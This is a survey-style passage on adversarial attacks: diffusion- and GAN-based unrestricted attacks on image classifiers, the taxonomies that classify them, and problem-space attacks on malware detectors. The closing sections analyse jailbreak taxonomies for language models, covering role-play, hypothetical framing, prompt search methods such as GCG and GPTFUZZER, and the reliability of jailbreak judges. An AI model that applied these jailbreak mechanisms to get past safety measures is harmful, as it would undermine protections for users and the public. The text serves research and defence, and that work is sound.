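*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a conflict between the attacker's two aims, keeping the image similar to the original and fooling the classifier. An optimiser that pursues both at once can get better at fooling the classifier by making the image less like the original. The paper's attack, APA, pursues the aims in separate stages. It first trains a small set of extra weights in the diffusion model to reproduce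 the given photograph, so that later changes to the noise alter the picture less. It then optimises the noise to fool a substitute classifier that the attacker has full access to.

The second stage adds two refinements. It pushes the classification towards a wrong label at each of the last ten denoising steps as well as in the final image, and it averages the gradient over intermediate images so that the result does not depend too closely on the substitute model. With a ResNet-50 substitute, the basic version fooled other models 48.3% of the time. The two refinements together raised the rate to 75.3%, and computing the gradient through the whole denoising process instead of approximating it raised it to 88.0%.

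Jiang and colleagues then tested twelve defences, using a vision transformer as the substitute. Six clean up the input, four are adversarially trained networks, and two are networks trained to rely less on texture. The table gives the average error rate over all twelve and the individual rates for two. DiffPure, one of the six that clean up the input, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the attack too.

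| Attack | Average of 12 defences | DiffPure | Adversarially trained vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 31.1% | 39.8% | 38.9% |
| cAdv (learned recolouring) | 20.1% | 32.9% | 20.6% |
| tAdv (texture) | 17.4% | 21.2% | 11.3% |
| Natural Color Fool | 31.6% | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| DiffPGD-MI (pixel noise, then diffusion) | 31.7% | 27.4% | 19.7% |
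| ACA | 57.5% | 63.7% | 51.1% |
| APA, approximate gradient | 63.6% | 63.0% | 45.6% |
| APA, full gradient | 70.2% | 71.2% | 42.1% |

On average, the attacks that optimise a latent code did about twice as well as the best of the others. But against the adversarially trained transformer (last column), the stronger version of APA did worse than ACA and barely better than a shift in hue and saturation, which needs no generative model.

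Part of APA's lead over ACA may come from a looser limit. APA can change each value of the noise by up to 0.4, while ACA's usual limit is 0.1. APA's images were still closer to their originals, with an LPIPS of 0.23 against 0.37 for ACA when the substitute was ResNet-50. A variant that changes the text prompt's representation instead of the noise lowered LPIPS to 0.09, but fooled other models only 62.1% of the time. LPIPS is an automatic measure, and in the SCOOTER study such measures tracked human judgement poorly.

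### The same object in a different picture

Zhang and colleagues give up the original picture and keep only the object in it. Their attack builds on a way of describing adversarial attacks with probabilities, in which the chance of producing an image x is proportional to a product:

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x)

The victim distribution p_vic is high for images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's target class. The distance distribution p_dis is high for images close to the original. If distance is the squared L2 norm, p_dis is a Gaussian centered on the original. The concept-based attack replaces p_dis with a distribution over all images of the same object.

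For example, suppose there are two candidate images, a photograph of a corgi and a picture of the same corgi on a beach, and p_vic gives them weights of 0.001 and 0.2. A distance distribution centred on the photograph might give them 0.99 and 0.01, so the products are about 0.001 and 0.002. The beach picture is then only twice as likely as the photograph, though it fools the classifier far better. If the distance distribution instead gives each image 0.5, because both are equally good pictures of the corgi, the beach picture becomes 200 times as likely.

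Zhang and colleagues built such a distribution by tuning Stable Diffusion XL on a handful of photographs of one corgi, then extending the collection with pictures generated from varied prompts written by GPT-4o. The attack draws several candidates and keeps the one for which the classifier ranks the target class highest. Under a cautious setting, it breaks ties by choosing the candidate for which the classifier is least confident in the target class, since very high confidence can mean that the picture looks less like the corgi. They report higher targeted success rates than with a single original, and they prove that, under certain conditions, a wider distance distribution lies closer to the victim distribution.

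### Searching with labels alone

Most of these attacks need gradients, from the target or from a substitute. An attacker who sees only the target's labels has to find the boundary between right and wrong answers by trial and error. This is easier in a generator's latent space, which has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Latent-HSJA searched StyleGAN's latent space with fewer than 20,000 queries per image, but it could submit only images that the generator could produce, and the generator did not reproduce the original image exactly.

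Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid the second problem by submitting

x′ = x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀)

where x₀ is the original image, z₀ is its latent code, z is the changed code and G is the decoder. Suppose a pixel is 0.50 in the original, but the decoder reproduces it as 0.47, and as 0.49 after the change. The attack adds only the difference of 0.02, giving 0.52, so the decoder's error of 0.03 does not enter the picture.

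To choose a search direction, the attack makes random changes to a latent code on the decision boundary and records which ones produce a wrong label. It then reverses the sign of the unsuccessful changes and averages them with the successful ones to estimate which direction leads to wrong labels. Next, it follows a curved path in the latent space to a boundary point closer to the original, and repeats the process.

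After 5,000 queries, the average LPIPS distance was below 0.01. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the changes were about a sixth the size of those made by the best earlier methods. Khine and colleagues also argue that the method doubles the number of dimensions available to the search, but their proof shows only that the number can at most double.

### Six roles for a diffusion model

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, June 2026) proposes sorting attacks by what the diffusion model does in them. The survey catalogues fifty papers, selected by hand from 154 records, and covers attacks on text models as well as image models.

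| Role of the diffusion model | Example |
|---|---|
| Generator trained for the attack | DiffusionAttacker learns to reword harmful requests so that a language model answers them |
| Fixed model with a changed latent code | DiffAttack inverts a photograph and alters its code until a classifier errs |
| Fixed model with guided denoising | AdvDiff adds a push towards a wrong label during denoising |
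| Ready-made model used as it is | A diffusion language model receives a harmful answer and fills in a prompt that would lead to it |
| Renderer | In IDEATOR, a vision-language model proposes attack ideas and a diffusion model draws them |
| Victim | An attacker inserts one word of agreement while a diffusion language model is denoising, which steers it towards harmful text |

For Alotaibi and Ahmed, the most important division is between attacks that use the diffusion model's gradients and those that use only the images it generates. The second kind works with any image generator, including one the attacker can reach only through a website. They also record the attacker's knowledge and number of queries separately, and use the grid to identify designs that nobody has tried.

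An attack can fit more than one of these roles. The survey lists APA under guided denoising, but APA also changes the latent code and trains extra weights. The survey also describes APA as a form of direct preference optimisation, a training method that Jiang and colleagues had rejected as unworkable for this purpose. Another attack in the catalogue targets DiffPure by computing gradients through its denoising steps. In that case the diffusion model is part of the defence, and the survey's list of roles does not cover this attack.

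### Mechanism or tool?

Unlike recolouring and warping attacks, attacks that use generative models are defined by the software that makes the image rather than by how the image is changed. Their results range from an almost invisible change to an entirely new image.

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Code of a fixed GAN | Class | Everything else |
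| Dunn and colleagues | The GAN itself | Class | Everything else |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | Style and noise inputs | Class | Colour, pose and objects, or only fine detail |
| Pan and colleagues | Starting noise | Most of the photograph | Local details, such as lettering |
| Zhang and colleagues | Choice among pictures of one object | The object's identity | Pose, viewpoint and background |
| Khine and colleagues | Code of an autoencoder | Nearly the whole appearance | Faint detail |

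The label can also cover almost any attack, including PGD, which makes it of little use to a defender. Song and colleagues point out that their method with added pixel noise becomes an ordinary norm-bounded attack if the "generator" is a numbered list of test images. They also treat hue shifts and geometric distortions as special cases, each with a suitable generator.

The results against defences support the same conclusion. DiffPGD-MI and ACA both use a diffusion model, but DiffPGD-MI averages 31.7%, almost the same as Natural Color Fool's 31.6% and far below ACA's 57.5%. Jiang and colleagues class DiffPGD as a texture attack because it adds pixel noise first and uses the diffusion model only to redraw the result.

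Attacks that search the outputs of one fixed generator form a narrower category than attacks that use generative models, and they share a mechanism. The generator determines which images the attacker can submit, much as a formula for rotation does, so a defender with a copy of it can produce such images and train on them. This defence worked against the latent search of Song and colleagues. It failed against the attack of Dunn and colleagues, which also uses a GAN but changes the generator after every round of defence.

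## How surveys sort the same attacks differently

Surveys use different criteria to classify attacks. *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision* (Xu, Lu and Wang, 2025) compared six earlier surveys and found that their taxonomies varied and had no common standard. The same attack can therefore be labeled "unrestricted" in one survey and something else in another.

### The criterion behind each scheme

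In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) define unrestricted attacks by where the image comes from. The attacker replaces a natural image with a generated one that means the same to people but not to the model. They call adding a visible object or pattern, such as a patch, to an existing image an "insertion attack". They chose this definition because it separates unrestricted attacks more clearly from conventional ones, but they do not keep to it strictly. Their formal problem statement allows the attacker to replace the image and does not require a limit on the norm of the change, so it would also cover a heavily recoloured photograph.

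Xu and colleagues classify each attack separately by the mistake the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, the kind of change the attacker makes, and what limits that change. The kinds of change are noise, spatial transformations, patches and "semantic" changes, which often come from a generative model. The limit can be a norm or a perceptual measure, such as SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure. If there is no explicit limit, the attack is unrestricted. Their list of 38 attacks includes ten of the twelve possible combinations of change and limit, so the kind of change does not determine the kind of limit.

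The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) groups attacks by whether the attacker makes the change in the pixels, the physical world or a latent space. It also distinguishes attacks that optimise a single image from attacks that use a generative model, but its chapters follow the first division.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, sort attacks by two criteria. The first is how the attacker generates the image, which may be in a single step, by iteration, by optimisation, by search or with a generative model. The second is what the attack's designers wanted to improve, such as stealth, speed, or success against other models or in physical settings. They do not separate targeted from untargeted attacks, because an attacker can usually switch between the two by changing the objective function.

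Pan and colleagues group earlier unrestricted attacks by whether they change an image's shape, texture or colour, and list attacks on a latent space separately. Their grouping comes from the background section of a paper that introduces a new attack, so it was not meant to cover the whole field.

### Six attacks under five schemes

The table shows where six attacks fall under each scheme. The placements are the researchers' own, except those marked with a dagger, which come from applying the scheme's definitions.

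| Attack | Akhtar and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv (flow field) | Gradient-based† | Spatial transformation, perceptual limit | Pixel space† | Optimisation, for stealth† | Shape |
| cAdv (learned recolouring) | Unclear† | Semantic, unrestricted† | Pixel space† | Optimisation, for stealth† | Colour |
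| Song and colleagues' generator search | Unrestricted† | Semantic, unrestricted | Latent space† | Generative model, for stealth† | Latent space† |
| Adversarial patch | Insertion | Patch, norm limit | Physical | Optimisation†, for physical robustness and stealth | No class |
| ACA (latent diffusion) | Unrestricted† | Semantic, unrestricted | Latent space† | Generative model, for stealth† | Latent space |
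| Rotation | Unclear† | Spatial transformation†, limit unclear | Pixel space, or physical if the attacker turns the object† | Search, aim unclear† | Shape† |

The five schemes are most consistent about the two attacks that use generative models. All of them put the generator search and ACA in the same class, although the generator search makes an image from scratch and ACA starts from a given photograph. This difference matters when an attacker needs specific content, such as a pirate who has to show a particular boxing match.

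The papers disagree more about stAdv. Xu and colleagues classify it as perceptually limited, and therefore not unrestricted. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, count it as unrestricted, along with rotations, colour changes, generator searches and attacks that limit a distance other than an Lp norm. The ten-year survey by Zhang and colleagues also counts spatial transformations and attacks with perceptual limits as unrestricted.

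The dispute is partly about what "unrestricted" means. If it means that no Lp norm limits the pixels, stAdv qualifies. If it means no explicit limit of any kind, an attack that keeps a perceptual distance below a threshold does not qualify. But stAdv penalizes uneven movement without setting a threshold, so "unrestricted" seems the better label even by Xu and colleagues' own definitions.

Liu and colleagues devised the method that won the 2021 competition "Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet" against more than 1,500 other teams, but they present it as a norm-bounded attack. They use "unrestricted" only for a second attack in the same paper, which changes an image's style.

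The surveys also classify the attacker's knowledge differently. Xu and colleagues call an attacker who can submit images and see the resulting labels a black-box attacker, while Zhang and colleagues call the same attacker gray-box because the labels reveal something about the model. For Guo and colleagues, a gray-box attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters. Akhtar and colleagues avoid the term and call partial knowledge of a model's internals "restricted knowledge white-box". Counts of gray-box attacks from these surveys therefore shouldn't be combined, because the surveys don't define the category the same way.

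### Do the classes overlap?

Four questions help to judge a taxonomy:

- Do its classes overlap?
- Does every attack have a place?
- Would two readers sort the same attacks alike?
- Does an attack's class predict anything that was not used to define the class?

An attack can belong to several classes if each class describes a different property of it. For example, a patch can be white-box, targeted and physical at once. But overlap is a problem when two classes are supposed to be alternatives.

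Dividing attacks by domain creates overlapping categories. Researchers have used the image generators BigGAN and StyleGAN to make natural-looking patches for attacking object detectors. Guo and colleagues class these patches as physical, but an attacker who designs a patch by adjusting a generator's latent code and then prints it for a camera to see has worked in both the latent and physical domains. Classifying attacks separately by where they are designed and where they are delivered would remove the overlap.

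The five generation methods in the ten-year survey overlap too. Song and colleagues' attack uses a generative model and searches its latent space by optimisation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can combine methods, such as iteration and optimisation. Their treatment of perceptual distance is harder to follow, because they describe perceptual measures as one way to limit the size of a change but place attacks with a perceptual limit in a group that they say does not limit size.

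Pan and colleagues put latent-space attacks under a separate heading from unrestricted attacks, yet they call their own attack unrestricted even though it works in a latent space. Their formal definition of an unrestricted attack also requires the "semantic distance" from the original to stay below a fixed value, so it still restricts how much the attack can change the original's meaning.

Pan and colleagues cite the work of Bhattad and colleagues under both texture and colour, and Liu and colleagues cite it under both colour and style transfer. The overlap is only apparent, because the paper contains two attacks, cAdv for colour and tAdv for texture, and surveys usually classify whole papers even though their classes describe attacks.

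### Does every attack have a place?

The grouping into shape, texture, colour and latent space has no class for a patch and no obvious class for artificial snow, which covers parts of a picture without changing the object's shape or colour.

A smaller gap in the scheme of Xu and colleagues is that rotation with a capped angle fits none of its three classes. The cap is an explicit limit, so the attack is not unrestricted under this scheme, but an angle is neither a norm of the pixel changes nor a perceptual measure. A fourth class, for limits on the parameters of a transformation, would cover rotation and most of the attacks in ImageNet-UA.

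Guo and colleagues describe a physical attack that briefly projects light onto a traffic sign and leaves no trace, and another that alters the heat pattern an infrared camera detects. Both fit easily under "physical", but in a scheme based on the kind of change, a reader would have to decide whether projected light counts as a patch, noise or a change of colour.

In the ten-year survey, attackers may produce unrestricted examples by any method, including larger perturbations. This class covers nearly every attack without a tight norm limit, but it is so broad that readers learn little about an attack from its label. Akhtar and colleagues faced a similar problem with their heading for advanced gradient-based attacks. They admit that nearly all white-box attacks would fit there, and they moved many to headings that better matched the attacks' aims.

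Guo and colleagues also use "latent space" broadly, to mean both the code from which a generator makes an image and the internal features of the network under attack. Changing the code lets an attacker control what the image looks like, but an attack that targets the network's features may still add ordinary pixel noise, chosen to disturb those features.

### Would two readers sort the attacks alike?

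Published classifications of an attack called TIM differ. TIM adds noise within an L-infinity limit. To find noise that also fools other models, it combines gradients from shifted copies of the image, but it does not shift the final image. Xu and colleagues class it as a transformation, apparently because of the shifted copies. Liu and colleagues class it as an L-infinity attack, and Zhang and colleagues list it among ways to make attacks work on other models.

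Xu and colleagues also list PerC-AL, an attack limited by perceptual colour distance, as a transformation, while Liu and colleagues group it with colour attacks. Xu and colleagues define a spatial transformation only in terms of geometry, so Liu and colleagues' grouping is probably more consistent with that definition.

Xu and colleagues classify patch attacks in two ways within a single list. They label the original 2017 adversarial patch as norm-limited but two later sticker attacks as unrestricted. Both labels are defensible, since a patch limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. A written rule would have to specify which of these two properties determines the label.

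Some definitions in the survey by Xu and colleagues would mislead a careful reader. They write that semantic attacks change an image's meaning while it continues to look similar. Most researchers instead require that people still see the same object even if the picture looks different, and ACA is a clear example. They also describe spatial attacks as working without significant changes to pixel values, but at a sharp edge, a tiny movement can change a pixel's value greatly.

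### How surveys choose and label papers

Survey authors decide which papers to read before they sort attacks. Akhtar and colleagues faced more than 3,000 papers that had appeared since their previous survey, and concentrated on peer-reviewed work from prestigious venues. Xu and colleagues picked classic and representative attacks and deliberately left out designs for narrow tasks. Such choices can make a scheme look more complete than it is if they exclude cases that are hard to classify.

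Alotaibi and Ahmed documented their choices in more detail for their June 2026 survey of attacks and defences that use diffusion models.

1. They searched six databases and the proceedings of major conferences for terms such as "diffusion model" together with "adversarial" or "jailbreak", and followed the references of the papers they found. After they removed duplicates, 154 records remained.
2. They read titles and abstracts and kept 94 records.
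3. They read those 94 papers in full and kept 50.
4. For each of the 50, they recorded the role of the diffusion model, the data, the target models, the attacker's knowledge and other details.

The first author did most of the screening under the second author's supervision, and they settled disagreements by discussion. No second person independently screened all the records. As a partial substitute, the researchers later gave two language-model agents the titles and short summaries of all 154 records. One agent applied the inclusion rule literally and rejected doubtful cases, while the other interpreted it more freely and accepted them.

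The researchers measured the agents' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance matters most when one class is much larger than the others. Suppose two readers sort 100 attacks into norm-bounded and unrestricted ones, and each puts 90 in the first class. If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the attacks. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17.

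The two agents agreed on 138 of the 154 records (89.6%). They would have agreed on 52.5% by chance, so kappa was (0.896 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.781, which researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement.

The reported figures match what would happen if the strict agent accepted exactly the 50 papers in the catalogue and the lenient agent accepted those 50 and 16 more. Chance agreement would then be (50/154 × 66/154) + (104/154 × 88/154), which gives the reported 52.5%. All the disagreement thus came from borderline papers, which the strict agent was told to reject and the lenient agent was told to accept.

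The researchers classify ten of the catalogue's 50 papers as baselines that do not use diffusion, although the main rule required diffusion to be an essential part of the attack or defence. Both agents accepted all ten, so their agreement is weak evidence that they applied the rule as written.

More importantly for a taxonomy, this kappa measures agreement on which papers to include, not on how to classify them. Classifying them is probably harder, because the agents made one yes-or-no decision per record, while the taxonomy has six roles and an attack such as APA fits more than one. To measure agreement on classification, at least two people would have to assign roles to the same papers independently, using only the written definitions.

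### Does a class predict anything else?

A class is more useful if the attacks in it share more than the trait used to group them. Data from Pan and colleagues allow a small test of their own grouping. They made a set of adversarial images against each of four models and tried each set on nine other models. The table shows the average success rate on those other models across all four sets. A lower LPIPS means a closer match to the original image.

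| Attack | Group | Fooled other models | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADef | Shape | 8.7% | 0.40 |
| tAdv | Texture | 23.3% | 0.24 |
| ACE | Colour | 14.1% | 0.18 |
| ColorFool | Colour | 19.7% | 0.51 |
| cAdv | Colour | 29.4% | 0.27 |
| Hue and saturation shift | Colour | 35.6% | 0.38 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 39.6% | 0.32 |
| ACA | Latent space | 57.4% | 0.60 |
| SCA | Latent space | 57.5% | 0.14 |

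Colour attacks vary too much in how well they work on other models for the category to be a good predictor of success. The best succeeded almost three times as often as the worst, and the only texture attack fell between them. The models misclassified images from the only shape attack little more often than unaltered images, which they got wrong 6.8% of the time, but one attack is not enough to judge a whole group.

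The two latent-space attacks had nearly identical success rates, well above the rest. This is the best evidence in the table that an attack's class can help predict its success rate. But both attacks use Stable Diffusion and allow the same maximum change to the latent code, so the similar rates may come from those shared choices. The two attacks also have the highest and lowest LPIPS values in the table, so their class does not predict how closely an image will resemble its original.

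The broader division between norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks was also a poor guide to attack strength in a 2022 experiment by Liu and colleagues. They tested images made on other models against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, which classified 66.9% of unaltered images correctly. Their L-infinity attack reduced its accuracy only to 64.7%. A recolouring attack reduced it to 62.8%, an existing attack that changes an image's style to 59.3%, and their improved version of the style attack to 28.5%.

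The last three attacks are all unrestricted, but only one was clearly more damaging than the L-infinity attack. The two style attacks share a mechanism, but the improved version adds momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, and varies the input during the search so that the result depends less on one model. In this case, the search method mattered more than the attack's class.

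Several of these schemes also group rotation and stAdv together as spatial attacks, although stAdv is better suited to gradient search and rotation to random search. The number of parameters the attacker can adjust would predict this difference better than the label "spatial", but none of the five schemes uses it as a criterion.

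## Groupings for text, language models and malware

Pixel norms have no direct counterpart for text or programs. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only keep, delete or replace a word. Researchers can count the edits, but the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to "the film was good" reverses the review with one edit, while replacing the sentence with "I enjoyed watching it" keeps the opinion but changes every word. A tight limit on edits would allow the first change and forbid the second.

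Image researchers use a norm to limit how much an attacker can change an image, so that a picture of a cat still shows a cat. This reason for having a norm doesn't apply to chatbots. As Rando and colleagues explain, a language model should never produce certain harmful content, whatever the input, so the attacker has no original to stay close to. A jailbreak is an input that gets past the model's safeguards against such content. Researchers could still set artificial limits, such as a fixed length for the text an attacker adds, but they have mostly chosen not to. Most attacks on text and programs are therefore unrestricted from the start.

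### The problem-space framework

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the problem space of real objects, such as programs and documents, from the feature space of lists of numbers that a classifier works on. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z). For images φ is differentiable, so an attacker can trace the gradient back to the pixels, but for programs it is usually neither differentiable nor invertible. For example, a classifier might record only which functions a program calls, and many programs, or none, may match a given list of functions.

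An attack in the problem space has to satisfy four constraints:

1. **Available transformations.** These are the changes the attacker can make. For example, an attacker may be able to add code to a program but not remove any without breaking it.
2. **Preserved semantics.** The altered object must still do what the original did. No general method can decide whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues require both to pass the same set of tests.
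3. **Plausibility.** The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it, which usually takes human judges to check.
4. **Robustness to preprocessing.** The attack must survive ordinary processing that involves no machine learning, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Pierazzi and colleagues applied the constraints to earlier attacks in several domains, including these four.

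| Constraint | Photographs | Text | Authorship of source code | PDF malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Any pixel value from 0 to 255 | Changes to characters or words | A fixed set of code changes, none to the layout | Adding or removing elements |
| Preserved semantics | Lp limit | Similar characters or words | Follows from the choice of changes | Tests confirm that the file still behaves the same way |
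| Plausibility | Lp limit | Few edits, and a user study | A survey of developers | The file still opens in a reader |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Not considered | Not considered | Survives changes to the layout | Fails if the defender removes incidental features |

For photographs, a single Lp limit is meant to both preserve the meaning and keep the change inconspicuous. In the other domains, researchers have to check these separately, and an attack can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a program may work perfectly but contain code that no programmer would write. The five action spaces of Gilmer and colleagues cover these two constraints (malware is content-constrained because it must still run), but not the other two.

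### A feature change that matches no program

Suppose an app store uses a linear classifier that gives games a positive score and tools a negative one. Three of its features record whether an app calls a map-drawing function (weight −0.5), imports the map library (+0.3) and contains coordinates (+0.1). A puzzle game has none of these features and scores 0.3.

In the feature space, changing only the first feature, δ = (1, 0, 0), lowers the score to −0.2, so the classifier labels the game a "tool". But no working program corresponds to this change, because an app can't call the function without importing the library and supplying coordinates. The nearest working program has all three features and scores 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the classifier still labels it a game.

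Pierazzi and colleagues call the two extra changes, η = (0, 1, 1), side-effect features. The attacker makes them only to satisfy the constraints, and they can push the score either way. The attacker's problem is then

minimise f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ + η) over all sequences of changes T that satisfy the four constraints

where f falls as the classifier moves towards the label the attacker wants.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on real objects requires a successful attack in the feature space. If no permitted change to the features fools the classifier, no program will. But a successful attack in the feature space does not guarantee one on real objects, as the puzzle game shows. It would if the attacker could turn every permitted feature change into a valid object. Digital images come close to this because an attacker can set each pixel independently, so image researchers could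 mostly ignore the distinction.

The number of changed features is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Pierazzi and colleagues tested two detectors of Android malware on apps from 2017 and 2018. One was a version of the other, hardened so that attackers would have to change more features. Their attack did have to change more features to evade the hardened detector, but it evaded both with every app that their software could modify without an error. The altered apps' overall statistics were similar for both detectors. Hardening also reduced the number of unaltered malware samples caught, from 5,330 of 5,952 to 4,108.

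Knowing the available transformations can suggest a defence. If attackers can only add features to a program, a defender can use a classifier whose suspicion score never falls when features are added. Pierazzi and colleagues report that in an earlier test on Windows malware, this design lowered the detection rate by an average of 13% and produced many false alarms.

### Three taxonomies for prompt security

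In *Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models*, Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) drew up separate taxonomies for attacks, defences and model weaknesses, and later added a large set of experiments.

Hong and colleagues sort attacks on language models first by the attacker's access and then by technique. Black-box attackers may rewrite a single prompt, use the model's replies to search for a better one, or work through a conversation of several turns. White-box attackers may use the model's internals to search for prompts, or change its parameters. Hong and colleagues treat these as different threats rather than weaker and stronger versions of one threat. For example, a filter that checks each message separately is not enough against an attack that builds up over a conversation.

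The taxonomy first divides defences by whether they aim to detect an attack or prevent harm. Detectors may examine the prompt, the reply or the model's internal state. Preventive methods may alter the prompt, train the model further, adjust its internals or control its output.

The third taxonomy describes the failure condition, the weakness in the model that an attack exploits. The last column shows how many of the 20 attacks in the experiments have each label.

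| Failure condition | What goes wrong | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Safety training covers unusual formats and languages poorly | 6 |
| Reliance on instructions | The model does not separate trusted from untrusted instructions | 5 |
| Persuasion | Human-like persuasion weakens refusals | 2 |
| Hypothetical scenarios | A fictional setting obscures the user's purpose | 7 |
| Learning from context | Material in the prompt overrides trained behaviour | 1 |
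| Ambiguity | The context leaves it unclear whether a request is harmful | 7 |
| Conditional compliance | The model is unsafe only under particular conditions, which ordinary tests can miss | 10 |
| Role-play | An assigned character displaces the safety rules | 1 |
| System features | Tools and other parts of the deployment have weaker safeguards | 0 |

The zero in the last row reflects the choice of experiments, which used single text prompts and no tools.

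### Labels that overlap

The counts add up to 39 for the 20 attacks because Hong and colleagues let an attack carry several labels. Sixteen attacks have more than one failure label. The labels record how an attack is put together, so a developer who repairs one weakness can see which others the attack may still exploit. But because the groups share attacks, comparisons between them are hard to interpret. If a defence stops an attack with three labels, the labels don't show which weakness the defence repaired.

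Other researchers avoid the overlap. *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) sorts attacks by their dominant mechanism. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses deterministic rules based on how an attack works, and records the type of harm separately because any mechanism can be used for any type of harm. Fixed rules make two readers more likely to sort an attack the same way, but a single label leaves the attack's other parts unrecorded.

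Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, put combinations in a class of their own. They distinguish three weaknesses:

- **Mismatched generalisation:** safety training does not cover something the model learned in its general training.
- **Competing objectives:** the aim of being helpful outweighs the aim of avoiding harm.
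- **Lack of robustness:** safety training covers a subject, but with too few examples.

An attack that exploits two or more of these is "mixed". Hong and colleagues did not use a mixed class for their own failure labels, but 16 of their 20 attacks would fit in one.

To compare types of attack, Hong and colleagues had to put each attack in a single group. Leaving out just one attack could then change which group ranked first. On six models available only through an online interface, attacks that disguise the wording of a prompt went from 2.3 percentage points ahead to 1.7 behind. On five models with public parameters, attacks that use a second language model to search for prompts went from 3.9 points ahead to 2.0 behind.

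One difference between groups did persist whichever single attack the researchers left out. They counted how often a model answered a plain request harmfully but stopped doing so once an attack rewrote it. For attacks that disguise a request or break it into parts, this happened with more than 20% of prompts on the five public models and fewer than 5% on the other six. The smaller models apparently often failed to understand the rewritten prompt.

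### Failure condition or procedure?

Peláez-González and colleagues argue that grouping attacks by the weakness they exploit gives a deeper understanding than grouping them by how the prompt is built, and that this should help developers find countermeasures. The three weaknesses they identify do suggest different repairs: wider safety training, a different balance between aims, or more examples. Blocking one unusual format stops only the attacks that use it, whereas safety training that works across formats would also cover formats that nobody has tried yet.

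An attack's failure condition is harder to establish than its procedure, because the code shows the procedure, while the failure label is a hypothesis about the model. Hong and colleagues labelled each attack by the weaknesses it "plausibly targets", and they warn that labels alone do not establish causes. A group can also be very broad. For example, "conditional compliance" covers half of their attacks, including all four that need white-box access.

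The reported results allow a small test of whether a failure label identifies a weakness that a defence could repair. If it does, the same defence should help against attacks that share the label. GPTFUZZER, which uses another language model to search for prompts, and GCG, which searches using the target's gradients, both have conditional compliance as their only failure label. RPO, a defence that adds tuned safety text to the prompt, cut GPTFUZZER's success rate by 36.2 percentage points but raised GCG's by at least 14.6.

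The comparison is not an entirely fair test of the label. Without a defence, GCG succeeded 8.2% of the time, while the same models gave harmful answers to 36.0% of the plain requests. GCG's prompts may have disrupted the models' responses, and RPO may have partly reversed that effect.

Grouping by procedure did not predict the effect of RPO either. Hong and colleagues put GPTFUZZER in the same procedural group as ReNeLLM, another attack that uses a language model to write prompts, yet RPO made ReNeLLM more successful. Procedure also did not predict an attack's strength, since five attacks with identical procedure labels had average success rates from 9.0% to 56.3% on the six online models.

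The better grouping depends on what the defender can change. A developer who can retrain the model needs to know why it fails, even if the first diagnosis is uncertain. A company that runs a filter in front of someone else's model can't repair the weakness, so grouping attacks by the attacker's access and procedure is more useful to it. Grouping by the attacker's aim is also limited, because, as *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) cautions, attacks with the same aim can work in quite different ways.

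### Measuring success

All these comparisons depend on deciding when an attack has succeeded, and Rando and colleagues doubt that researchers can do this reliably for jailbreaks. "Harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched replies for set phrases, and most now use another language model as the judge. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters replies much as the judge does can score almost perfectly without stopping the attacks the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to reproduce a result.

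Experiments by Hong and colleagues support this view. They gave a judge from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak test, the same 100 replies in two ways. It classified 83.0% as harmful when the replies came with the attacker's full prompt, but 3.0% when they came with the original request. Another judge, given only the replies, classified 27.0% as harmful. The choice of judge also affected whether RPO seemed to work. On average, RPO raised attack success by 3.2 percentage points according to the main judge, had no clear effect according to the HarmBench judge, and lowered success by 2.0 points according to a simple search for refusal phrases. Hong and colleagues did not check any of the judges against human ratings.

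Maple and colleagues compared their automated judges with people and found that the judges tended to label safe replies as unsafe. Across eight models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain prompts to 18.65% under attack. Three models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. These models may have been robust, may have misunderstood the altered prompts, or may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The judges may also have made mistakes. The researchers left one of their twelve attacks, from the category "Content Framing & Deception", out of the results because the automated judges could not assess it properly.

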